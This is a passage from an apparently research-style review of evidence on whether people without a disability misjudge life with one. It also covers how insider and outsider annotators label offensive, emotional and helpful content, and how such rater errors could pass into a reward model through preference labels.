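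A related error is to judge the moment of loss instead of the years after it. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, write that someone asked to value blindness may value going blind instead of being blind. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, studied a much smaller misfortune, reading a news article in which a child dies. People's predictions of how bad they would feel roughly matched how readers felt immediately, but were much too high for how readers felt two minutes later. The 94 people who made predictions from a short summary averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among the people who read the article, those who reported their feelings at once averaged 4.33, a difference from the prediction small enough to be due to chance. Those who first watched a neutral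 two-minute video averaged 2.93.

Finally, outsiders often have very little information. Brazier and colleagues cite a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when asked about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". A healthy person who reads that the same patient can or can't walk takes the word literally.

When a description gives little detail, people may judge by the label instead. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, asked people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia, none of whom had experience of lung disease, to rate quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Some read about a person whose lung condition makes him short of breath only after extreme exertion, such as jogging three blocks. They gave him an average of 54.9, although the researchers point out that he is probably fitter than most Americans. Others read about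 a person who is breathless even when sitting in a chair, and gave him an average of 39.1, only 16 points lower. Patients with lung disease rated the two people 29 points apart.

The words "lung condition" may have lowered the rating of the fit man, though people who have nothing to compare with also tend to choose numbers near the middle of a scale. A study of sports fans by Lau and colleagues, which the Happier Lives Institute also describes, provides better evidence on labels. People predicted how unhappy a fan would be after a defeat, and those who knew which team the fan supported predicted about twice as much unhappiness as those who did not. A rater who knows only that someone "has dementia" or "uses a wheelchair" could make the same kind of mistake, although the study did not test judgments about illness or disability.

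### Do people overpredict feelings in general?

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. If the bias is widespread, outsiders' pessimism about life with a disability is one example of it. *Misimagining the unimaginable*, by Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues, treats it that way and notes that people often overestimate how much chronic illness and disability would affect them emotionally. But psychologists disagree about how general the bias is.

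Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the way researchers asked their questions had exaggerated how much people overestimate their emotional reactions to events. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will be "in general" a few days later. Afterward, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people thought the first question was about their feelings about the election and the second was about their lives.

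They tested this with 394 students before and after the American election of 2008. Supporters of John McCain predicted that they would feel very little happiness if Barack Obama won, about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. After Obama won, those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those asked about their happiness with the result were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Across both candidates' supporters, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 when the later question mentioned the result and 0.30 when it didn't. In a second study, students predicted their happiness "in general" after an election and then explained how they had read the question. At least three quarters thought it was about the election.

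Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies. People overestimated by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, when they reported their general feelings after a delay. The average error was close to zero when they reported their feelings about the event itself right afterwards.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), the best-known defenders of the impact bias, rejected this analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well*. They said that Levine and colleagues had omitted many contradictory studies, used a faulty classification, merged experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some of the studies they included. For studies of how people felt about an event immediately afterwards, Wilson and Gilbert's recoding raised the average error from −0.01 to 0.50 standard deviations. Levine and colleagues replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies instead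 of stating a rule and applying it to all of them. Both figures are uncertain because the category contains only seven studies.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood some time later, which is the case most like a rater's task. They still disagree about how much of the error comes from confusing questions. Confusion accounts for part of it, because students' predictions of their general happiness after a disappointing grade rose from 4.33 to 5.14 when Levine and colleagues added two questions to clarify what they were asking. Confusion is less likely to explain the dialysis study, in which healthy people estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood. That is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel when thinking about dialysis.

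In the two later field studies by Lench and colleagues, people again predicted the strength of their feelings about an event better than its effect on their mood. They were also poor at predicting how often they would have those feelings, and further experiments traced this error to changes in how often people thought about the event. This fits the focusing illusion well. But Patel and Urry (2024) call the findings on the strength of feelings inconsistent, since some studies show overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate predictions.

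A rater may therefore be right that the paralysed woman will feel grief whenever she thinks about her accident, but wrong about how much of the week she will spend thinking about it.

### Whether insiders' ratings mean what they seem to

A patient who rates her life at 70 out of 100 may mean 70 for someone as ill as she is. Psychologists call this kind of change in what a person means by a point on a scale "scale recalibration". If patients do this, their 70 would describe a worse life than a healthy person's 70, and part of the gap between the two groups' ratings would come only from how they use the scale.

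People do shift their standards in this way. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was simply "perfect health", they apparently took this to mean perfect health for someone their age.

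To test whether recalibration explains the gap, Lacey and colleagues recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 25 situations on a scale from 0 to 100, then saw their ratings in order and could change them. The situations ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included both diseases as well as problems unrelated to health, such as a bad marriage. Patients who just used higher numbers would rate everything higher and leave their own disease in the same place in the order, whereas patients who saw their own disease differently would rank only that disease higher.

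The results matched the second pattern. Patients ranked their own disease higher than people without it did. Lung patients and diabetes patients each rated the other group's disease much as healthy people did. The three groups' average ratings across the whole list were also about the same. Lacey and colleagues concluded that recalibration could not explain the gap.

That conclusion is too strong for the lung patients. Judging by the published test statistics, diabetes patients rated the description of their disease about 10 points higher than healthy people did, but lung patients rated theirs only about 3 points higher. The gap is much wider when patients rate their own lives. Lung patients who said their condition was like the one described rated their quality of life at 72.3, while healthy people rated the description at 54.4. The ranking test addresses only the gap of about 3 points between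 the two groups' ratings of the description, so it doesn't account for most of this 18-point difference.

Lung patients rated their own lives about 14 points higher than a description of their own condition. They may have recalibrated, comparing themselves with other ill people when they rated their own lives but not when they rated the description. The focusing illusion could also explain the gap, because the description was a single sentence about getting out of breath and mentioned nothing else in the person's life. If so, even people who have a condition make the outsider's mistake when they judge a description of it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

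The study does show that patients recognized their losses. Healthy participants rated their own quality of life at 82.7, diabetes patients at 78.5 and lung patients at 73.0. By these reports, both diseases make life worse, though by less than healthy people imagine.

### How much depends on the method

Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that much of the gap comes from the way researchers measure it. They gave the same 17 descriptions of ill health to 48 Dutch cancer patients, 27 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public. Each description covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Without telling the patients, the researchers included a description of each patient's own health. Participants ranked the descriptions, then placed them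 all on one scale, then valued each separately in a time trade-off over ten years.

Patients and the public ranked the cards similarly, and differed only moderately when they placed them on the scale. In the time trade-offs, patients gave higher values to almost every card. After adjusting for what the cards described, people with arthritis gave values 0.12 higher than the public on the 0-to-1 scale, and cancer patients 0.07 higher. Krabbe and colleagues attribute the gap to the time trade-off method, which mixes the value of health with the value of a longer life. Many people refuse to give up any years, and the patients were on average 20 years older than the public sample, so ten years may have meant something different to them. They conclude that members of the public can stand in for patients, as long as people compare many conditions side by side.

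The patient groups in this study were small, and some of the patients had little experience of living with illness. The 48 cancer patients had received their diagnosis only four to six weeks earlier, and 19 of them reported no problems on any of the five points. More importantly, both patients and healthy people were judging cards, which leave out most of a person's life. They may agree about a card that lists five problems and still disagree about the life of someone who has them.

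This may also be why patients and the public gave similar rankings in Krabbe and colleagues' study but not in Lacey and colleagues' 2008 study. Krabbe's cards named no disease, so patients had less reason to recognise a life they knew. In one telling exception, both patient groups ranked a card describing only some trouble walking as less severe than the public did.

The way a task is presented can change ratings more than illness does. In the juror study, Lacey and colleagues showed other participants five descriptions together, from mild to severe. The gap between ratings of the mildest and most severe conditions grew from 16 points to 45 among healthy people, and from 29 to 67 among patients. Lacey and colleagues explain the patients' larger gap by where each group starts. To someone with moderate lung disease, the mild case is a gain and the severe case is a loss, whereas a healthy person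 sees both as losses.

Raters of AI answers usually see one person's situation at a time. For example, they compare two replies to a question about lung disease rather than two people with the disease. This makes them more like the jurors who read a single description and could barely distinguish a jogger from someone breathless in a chair.

### Memory and denial

Insiders may also misremember. The Happier Lives Institute reports that colonoscopy patients judged the total pain of the procedure by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and did not remember longer procedures as more painful. In a study of kidney transplants, patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, but a year after the operation they rated it only about 15 points higher. They also remembered their lives before the transplant as much worse than they had rated them at the time, which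 made the operation seem more successful than it did by those earlier ratings.

Such errors affect people who look back on an illness more than people who are living with one. The dialysis patients, who reported their moods throughout the week, remembered it accurately. Former patients have lived both with and without the condition, but they have to rely on memory to judge life with it.

Smith and colleagues examined this problem in a 2006 study of colostomies, operations after which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, and former patients rated life with one lower than current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. The study's title, *Misremembering colostomies?*, suggests that former patients forget how well they coped. Alternatively, current patients may be too positive, because believing that a colostomy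 isn't so bad makes it easier to live with.

The former patients may also have been right about their own experience. A later study by Smith and colleagues, described by the Happier Lives Institute, found that people with a reversible operation were less satisfied with life than people with a permanent one, apparently because people adapt less to a condition they expect to end. The former patients had all had the reversible kind, so their low ratings could be accurate memories of a worse time, in which case neither group was mistaken. The hope of an operation might likewise slow the paralysed woman's adaptation.

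Denial is harder to test than memory. Helgesson and colleagues accept that patients may see their lives as better than they are because they need to. Frequent mood reports make this less likely, since it is easier to overstate how good a whole life is than to overstate 40 separate moments, but a determined person could still do it. No study described here measures how common denial is or how much it raises ratings. Lacey and colleagues' 2008 results make wholesale denial unlikely, because patients with lung disease and diabetes rated their lives below those of healthy people.

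A simpler problem, which Brazier and colleagues point out, is that people whose illness has hurt them most may be unable or unwilling to take part in surveys. Insiders' average ratings can then be too high even if every answer is honest and accurate.

### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Philosophers raise a different doubt, which is that a person may be truly content only because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. The usual term for wants that have adjusted in this way is adaptive preferences. In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their happiness is a poor guide to how well they live. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

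The most extreme version is the "happy slave". Helgesson and colleagues quote Jonathan Wolff and colleagues, who describe the argument that even a slave who is happy and prefers slavery to freedom has real interests that slavery undermines. If that is right, neither happiness nor preference settles how good a life is. Similarly, the paralysed woman might adapt so well that she no longer minds being unable to climb a mountain, and an outsider could still count the missed opportunity as a loss.

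The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies in *The Minority Body* (2016) that this line of thought can dismiss sound testimony. Everyone's wants fit their circumstances to some degree, and we don't usually think that a short man who has lost interest in playing professional basketball is deceiving himself. To show that a want is defective, we need a separate reason to believe that the circumstances are bad. We have plenty of such reasons in the case of slavery, but with disability the reason is often just the common belief that disabled lives are worse, which disabled people's testimony disputes. Barnes holds that disability is not in itself a misfortune, although it can involve particular losses and society can make it much harder to live with.

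Barnes replies that if outsiders treat an unhappy disabled person as evidence that disability is bad, and a happy one as evidence only that disability has distorted her judgement, then nothing a disabled person could report would count against the outsiders' view. But this doesn't establish that every contented person has lost nothing. The same reasoning also requires taking unwelcome testimony seriously, including the German and British household surveys, in which people themselves reported lasting falls in well-being after becoming disabled.

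One way to judge who is mistaken is to ask how the person adapted. Of the ways of adapting that Menzel and colleagues list, gaining skills and finding new activities look like real improvements in a life, while denial, forgetting what full health is like and resigning oneself to less look more like reasons to doubt the person's rating. Some cases are hard to classify. Helgesson and colleagues found stoicism, in which people make their happiness depend only on what they can achieve, among the arguments both for trusting patients and for trusting the public.

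The complaint that insiders don't know what they are missing also applies more to someone born deaf, who has never heard music, than to the paralysed woman, who walked for 34 years. If she later says that she doesn't greatly miss walking, she is speaking from experience, though she may remember it imperfectly.

### Which question each argument answers

Health services need values for different conditions when they decide which treatments to fund, and health economists have argued for decades about whose values to use. Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles and found 16 arguments for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. About 50 of the articles favoured patients' values on the grounds that patients know what the condition is like. Arguments for the public's values include the claims that patients have adapted too well, that they have an interest in getting treatment,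 and that taxpayers should decide how to spend their money. When the review appeared, the agency that assesses treatments in England and Wales recommended the public's values, while its Swedish counterpart preferred those of people with the condition.

Helgesson and colleagues concluded that patients are the most accurate source overall, mainly because they are better informed, though they did not regard the matter as settled. One of the reviewers had earlier published a set of values based on people's own experience. They set aside the argument about taxpayers because who should control a budget is a different question from who knows what an illness is like. They also gave little weight to the worry that patients would make life without a treatment sound worse to get it funded, because patients usually rate such lives higher than the public does.

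Whether patients can be wrong depends on what they are rating. Helgesson and colleagues point out that if a state of health is only how it feels to the patient, there is no outside standard by which the patient's rating could be inaccurate. If it also includes what the patient can do, outsiders may notice losses that the patient has stopped noticing. The table groups the main arguments by question.

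| Argument | How does the life feel? | How good is it, and what is worth giving up to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders focus on the condition and forget the rest of life | Strong reason to trust insiders | Relevant, because people weigh up a life partly by how they expect it to feel |
| Outsiders underestimate adaptation | Strong reason to trust insiders, for conditions people adapt to | Relevant, but some forms of adaptation may hide a loss |
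| Insiders use the scale differently | Reason to doubt their numbers, though the ranking test found no sign of it | Affects ratings, but not a direct choice between two options |
| Insiders are in denial | Reason for doubt, of unknown size | Reason for doubt, of unknown size |
| Insiders have lowered their expectations | No reason for doubt, since contentment is still contentment | The main reason to question their judgement |
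| Insiders have lost opportunities they no longer miss | No bearing | Reason to listen to outsiders as well |
| Taxpayers should decide how to spend their money | No bearing | No bearing on the value of the life, only on who controls the budget |

The evidence mostly favours insiders on the factual question of how happy they are. The most serious philosophical challenge to their testimony is that they may have learned to want less, but someone who is happy for that reason is still happy. The remaining doubts concern rating scales, memory, denial and missing respondents, and it is hard to see how these could explain a gap as large as the one in the dialysis study. The case is weaker for conditions that researchers have studied only with one-off ratings, and it does not justify assuming that every insider is doing well.

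On the evaluative question, insiders know more about life with the condition, but not always about the full health it is compared with. Brazier and colleagues observe that a time trade-off requires patients to imagine full health, which some have not had for many years and may find as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness. Patients must also imagine ten more years in their present condition, followed by death. The resulting health-state value is therefore partly a prediction, even when the person giving it has had the condition for decades.

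Knowing how a life feels also doesn't settle what someone should risk to change it. Two people with the same injury and the same everyday moods could reasonably make opposite decisions about the surgery, because one has small children and the other has always cared most about climbing. A rater who prefers the answer that favours surgery may have misjudged how paralysis feels, or may just care more about walking than the woman does. Reports from people who live with paralysis can correct the misjudgment. If the difference is one of values, the woman's priorities matter more than the rater's or those of other people with her injury.

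## How annotators label material about groups they do not belong to

Outsiders' mistakes about other people's lives can affect a reward model only by changing the labels it learns from. No published study appears to have tested whether raters who misjudge how a life feels also choose different AI answers for the person living it. But researchers have often compared the labels that insiders and outsiders give the same material. Most of these studies cover insults and hate speech. A few cover emotions, the usefulness of an answer or the pleasantness of an event, which are closer to what a rater must judge about the paralysed woman's future.

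### Offensive posts

The most detailed comparison comes from *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. Each post contains a statement from an earlier collection of machine-written remarks about minorities. In 4,302 of the posts, the researchers added an AI-written comment before and after the statement to imitate an online discussion. Three insiders and three outsiders, from a pool of 828 people living in the United States, labelled each post, producing about 40,000 labels. They rated how toxic the post would be to the group it was about, from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic. Outsiders therefore had to predict how other people would take a remark, much as a rater has to predict how an answer will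 serve someone else.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, and outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic. Outsiders tended to see harm where insiders saw none (which the researchers call "amplified harm") in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. They more often overlooked harm that insiders saw ("missed harm") in posts about Asian people. The two were roughly balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders may overestimate harm to some groups because Americans have become more sensitive to offence against them. The comments added for context brought insiders and outsiders closer together on posts about Asian and Black people but pushed them further apart on posts about the other six groups.

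Group membership doesn't explain all of the 27.5 per cent. Individual annotators agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.30 and 0.47 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two panels of three people from the same group would therefore also disagree about many posts. The better evidence of a group effect is that the disagreements leaned in one direction for some groups. Insiders' and outsiders' ratings also differed by more than chance would explain, though only weakly for Latino and Mexican people.

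Earlier research found the opposite tendency. In *STAR*, the 2024 study of attacks on language models, testers tried to make an AI system produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Insiders judged that the system had broken the rule against hate speech in 50 per cent of these conversations, while outsiders did so in 41 per cent. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In their written explanations, insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the system did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to excuse a conversation if the system had added a disclaimer.

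A larger analysis found differences in both directions. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) used about 136,000 labels on posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube to compare insiders with outsiders on 29 characteristics, such as being Muslim or being a woman. At a lenient significance threshold, insiders flagged more hate than outsiders on ten characteristics and less on six. The dataset records whether a post attacks disabled people but not whether the annotator is disabled, so it can't show how disabled annotators differ. Young adults flagged hate against blind and deaf people less often than other annotators did, but this result rests on only a few hundred labels.

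Giorgi and colleagues also told a language model to label each post as if it had the annotator's age, race, religion and other characteristics. The model's resulting biases barely correlated with those of the human annotators, which is a reason to doubt that a developer can replace insiders with an AI judge just by telling it to act like an insider.

### Classifiers trained on insiders' labels

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the choice of annotators affects a trained system. They trained copies of a small open language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to classify posts as toxic or non-toxic, using different labels for each copy. They then tested the copies on 669 new posts and counted an answer as correct if it matched the insiders' label.

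| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of insiders and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

Insiders' labels gave the best result, but outsiders' labels produced almost three quarters of the same improvement. The gap between the copies trained on insiders' and outsiders' labels is about 19 of the 669 posts, and chance could explain part of it. The gap between insiders' labels and the majority vote is about two posts. The test also favours the insider-trained copy by design, because insiders supplied the correct answers. Their answers are a reasonable standard for judging whether a remark would hurt their own group, but the experiment doesn't provide separate evidence that the insiders are right. It does suggest that a model can learn some of the difference between two groups' labels.

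Training on a group's labels may not produce the best model of that group. In another experiment, described in *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. Classifiers trained on one group's answers were not usually the best at predicting that group's answers. Some groups' answers, such as those of people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict no matter whose answers the classifier was trained on.

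These annotators also guessed how the average American would answer. Race and LGBTQ+ identity affected these guesses but had no reliable effect on the annotators' own judgments. Asking raters what someone else would want may therefore reveal differences between them that asking about their own preferences would not.

### Comments about disabled people

None of the eight groups in *ModelCitizens* is defined by disability or age. The closest comparison for disability is *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), which concerns ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The researchers collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, of which 175 were ableist and 25 were not. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate samples of the comments on ten-point scales.

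On average, disabled participants rated the ableist comments 7.07 for toxicity and 7.15 for ableism, while non-disabled participants rated them 6.01 and 6.19. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings to the 25 other comments, so disabled participants were not just choosing higher numbers for everything. However, the study treats disabled people as one group. A blind participant rating a comment about autism may be almost as much of an outsider as a participant with no disability.

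Three of the four language models in the study (versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude) also rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. The gaps were largest for remarks that sound kind. One comment called autism a gift that "makes you smart"; disabled participants rated its toxicity at 9.67, and GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. Three commercial toxicity filters did much worse than the language models, giving the ableist comments average ratings between 3.34 and 4.03.

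In a follow-up, *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), Phutane and Vashistha translated 100 of the comments into Hindi and compared the responses of 45 disabled people in India with those of 130 in the United States. On the English versions of the ableist comments, the Indian participants gave an average toxicity of 7.13 and the Americans 6.55. Group members in one country may therefore not speak for those in another. But the Indian participants also rated the harmless comments as more toxic, by an even larger margin (2.64 against 1.58), so they may have used the scale differently. Despite their higher scores, their written explanations showed more tolerance of ableist comments and more interest in what the speaker had intended.

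The American AI models now rated the comments as more ableist than disabled people in either country did, while the Indian models tended to give lower ratings. Gemini changed the most. In the first study it was the most lenient of the four language models, averaging 5.49, and in the second a different version was the harshest of eight, averaging 9.32. The two studies used slightly different scales and sets of comments, but those differences can hardly explain so large a change. An AI judge's error on such questions can reverse between versions, so a developer who corrects for it may have to check again after every update.

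### Reading a writer's emotions

When insiders and outsiders disagree about toxicity, there is no independent way to tell who is right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had a clearer standard, the writers' own labels. They recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their own posts and labelled each as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. For each post, six annotators then tried to identify the same emotions. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

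The researchers gave annotators a score, with a maximum of 1, that combined the share of their choices that were correct with the share of the writer's emotions they found. Insiders scored 0.32 and outsiders 0.28, a small but reliable difference. Five AI models averaged 0.40. The models' choices were correct no more often than the insiders', but the models found half of the emotions the writers had marked, compared with 29 per cent for insiders and 24 per cent for outsiders. For grief and sadness, insiders did as well as the AI models or better.

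Both groups' labels therefore differed much more from the writer's than from each other's. This may be partly because the list of emotions was long and some of them overlap. Even so, an insider who shares the writer's age, gender and race is a stranger to the writer, and replacing outsiders with such insiders would correct only a small part of the error. Insiders who shared an experience such as paralysis might read posts about it more accurately, but Li and colleagues did not match people on experience. Their annotators also had an easier task than a rater who has to predict feelings, because the writer had already put the emotion into words.

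### What is useful to someone else

Studies of blind people more closely resemble the work of AI raters, because participants judge answers meant to help someone. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 600 questions that blind or partially sighted people had asked about their own photographs. Human experts and six AI models wrote the answers, and both blind and sighted people rated a sample. Even sighted raters who could not see the photograph, and so were in much the same position as a blind user, predicted blind people's preferences poorly. Blind raters considered extra details less relevant than sighted raters did and were more likely to find a wrong answer plausible.

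Insiders can therefore be the best judges of their own needs and still not know enough to judge an answer. The paralysed woman knows better than any rater how much walking matters to her, but she may not know whether a chatbot gave her the right odds for the operation.

Outsiders do better on some questions of usefulness. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), 16 blind or partially sighted people and 59 sighted people rated descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. The two groups' average ratings were positively correlated on all five questions, including overall quality and the relevance of the details. The main difference was that blind participants, unlike sighted ones, tended to prefer longer descriptions, although popular guidelines often recommend short ones. With only four blind people rating each description, the study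 could have missed smaller differences.

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), six blind or partially sighted people rated AI descriptions of their surroundings on criteria including how much fear the descriptions caused and how easy they were to act on. Sighted annotators then built a larger preference dataset by following guidelines drawn from blind users. A sighted rater might notice that a description is accurate and well written but miss that it would frighten someone about to cross a road.

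Insiders may also disagree with professionals about what helps them. *NeuroBridge* (2025), which describes a tool for communication between autistic and non-autistic people, cites *"It's the only thing I can trust"*, a 2024 study in which autistic workers preferred an AI system's advice about communication at work to a human adviser's. A practitioner who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of the AI advice was questionable. The workers knew which advice they found clear and comfortable, but both they and the practitioner could be wrong about whether it would improve the workers' relations with colleagues.

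Clinicians are the professionals most likely to rate health answers. In *STAR*, medical professionals judged whether conversations had broken the AI system's rules on medical topics. Their training suits them to this task, because whether a claim about a drug is false doesn't depend on who reads it. But patients did not rate the same conversations, so the study can't show whether clinicians and patients would prefer different answers. Comparing their ratings would be especially useful for advice that depends on a patient's future quality of life, because many doctors expect disabled people to have a worse quality of life.

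### How pleasant an event is, and what is normal

Annotators for one older dataset made judgments very close to affective forecasts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of scenarios for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments. For one part of it, crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. In one example, learning on your birthday that you have cancer is ranked as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. From about 23,000 pairs, models learned to give each scenario a single score for pleasantness, much as a reward model learns to score answers.

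The workers had to rank the scenarios from the point of view of a typical person from the United States. Other workers then ranked them again, and the researchers discarded scenarios that caused substantial disagreement. This removed confusing examples, but it could not remove mistakes that almost all the workers shared. Nobody asked people who had lived through the events, so the dataset can't show whether the workers made such mistakes. Many examples also concern a single moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, which may be as bad as everyone imagines even if people misjudge the years that follow.

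Annotators can also assume a typical body or mind when they decide which answer is correct. *Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) examines 900 questions from three datasets that developers use to test AI models' common sense. One question asks what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid, and the official answer is a full stomach. For a person with long COVID, which often causes digestive problems, indigestion may be a better answer. Five of the researchers marked questions whose official answer would be impossible or very unlikely for someone with autism, long COVID or impaired vision. In each dataset, 14 to 17 per cent of the questions were flagged by at least one annotator with the relevant disability.

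Those figures depend heavily on counting every objection. Two annotators had each of the three disabilities, and each pair agreed in flagging no more than 2 per cent of the questions in any dataset. The annotators also ran the study, so they had reason to expect the problem they were looking for. The result is weak evidence of how common such questions are, though the breakfast example shows how they can arise. Three AI models, including GPT-5, generally matched the annotators' flags no better than chance, but those flags were hard to match because the annotators disagreed with one another.

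Disabled people also disagreed with each other in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), which used short AI-written stories about disabled characters. In one story, Emily, a blind woman, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants labelled this as ableist, and objections included excessive praise and low expectations about Emily's quality of life. This label is one of the few in these studies that concern how good a disabled person's life is, and it shows that disabled people may disagree about whether a sentence makes a bleak assumption about such a life.

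The study also compared disabled people's notes on the ableism in the stories with GPT-4o's. Disabled readers agreed equally with both sets but significantly preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. A preference label would have recorded only that they preferred GPT-4o's notes.

### Why a gap on one question may not appear on another

The focusing illusion and the neglect of adaptation, which help explain outsiders' pessimism about disability, don't apply well to insults. Outsiders and insiders both have only a sentence or two to judge, so outsiders have much less to overlook. Their disagreements are more likely to come from how often each has heard the remark before, whether they think the speaker meant well, and how bad they think it would be to let a real insult pass. Whether or not a study finds a gap in offensiveness labels, it therefore provides little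 evidence about whether the same annotators would judge someone's happiness correctly.

This also helps explain why the errors go in different directions. Outsiders who worry about overlooking racism may flag too much, while those who have never been condescended to may mistake condescension for kindness. Blind raters can trust a wrong answer too much because they can't check it against the photograph. None of these errors follows from a general tendency to rate other people's lives too low.

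An outsider could underestimate how much a remark harms a disabled person and also overestimate how bad that person's life is. Non-disabled participants thought demeaning comments about disabled people were less harmful than disabled participants did, whereas emergency staff thought life with a spinal cord injury was far worse than injured people reported. Pity might produce both errors. A man who assumes that a wheelchair user must be miserable may see nothing wrong with telling her that she is brave to go shopping. Training raters to notice more harm might help them recognise such remarks as insulting, but it would not correct the belief that disabled people are miserable and could even reinforce it.

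In a direct test, raters would predict how people with a condition rate their own lives, and researchers would compare the predictions with those people's actual ratings. The raters would then choose between answers that were equally accurate and well written but differed in how bleakly they portrayed the condition. To find out whether the predictions caused the choices, researchers could show the actual ratings to a randomly selected half of the raters before they chose.

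Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ran a similar experiment on people's beliefs about the abilities of the AI agent they are helping to train. These beliefs significantly affected which behaviour people preferred, and simple interventions could change the beliefs. What an agent can do is a very different subject from how paralysis feels, but the result shows that a rater's mistaken belief about a fact can change a preference label.

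## How a shared mistake passes from labels into a reward model

An outsider can badly misjudge someone's quality of life and still give the same preference label as an insider. Suppose the paralysed woman asks which of two wheelchair-accessible flats she should rent. A rater who thinks her life is much worse than it is will underrate both outcomes by the same amount, so his mistake doesn't affect which answer he prefers.

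The reward model won't learn the mistake from that label, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Raters also compare answers to the same prompt, so they never have to rank the woman's life against the life of someone who asked a different question.

The mistake stops cancelling when it affects one answer more than the other. This can happen in several ways:

- The answers lead to different conditions. If one favours the operation and the other favours living with paralysis, underrating life with paralysis counts only against the second.
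- The answers differ in pity or hope. A rater who believes that paralysed people are miserable may think a hopeful answer is false and a gloomy one honest, even if both give the same advice.
- The answers divide something between people. A charity might ask whether to pay for a treatment that gives a paralysed person ten more years of life, or one that gives someone else seven and a half years in full health.

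In the charity's case, someone who values a year with paralysis at 0.80 of a healthy year counts the ten years as eight healthy ones and helps the paralysed person. Someone who values it at 0.65 counts them as six and a half and helps the other person. (Many people object to allocating treatment by such calculations.) The lower value would also make a cure for paralysis seem to add 0.35 of a healthy year to each year of life, instead of 0.20. Underrating life with a disability therefore makes cures seem more valuable, but makes treatments that keep disabled people alive seem less so.

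### The operation in numbers

Some illustrative numbers can show how large the effect might be in the woman's choice. Suppose that, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, insiders give life with her condition a health-state value of 0.80 and outsiders give it 0.65. The operation has a 75 per cent chance of restoring full health and a 25 per cent chance of killing her, so its average value is 0.75. Insiders would therefore refuse it and outsiders would accept it. To be rid of the condition, insiders would accept a risk of death of up to 20 per cent, and outsiders up to 35 per cent.

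Multiplying these values by ten turns them into scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the scores to give the chance that each kind of rater prefers the answer in favour of living with the condition.

| | Score for living with the condition | Score for the operation | Difference | Chance of preferring the answer for living with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Outsider | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 | 27% |

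The multiplier sets how consistently raters act on their opinions. Without it, the differences would be +0.05 and −0.10, and both groups would choose almost at random.

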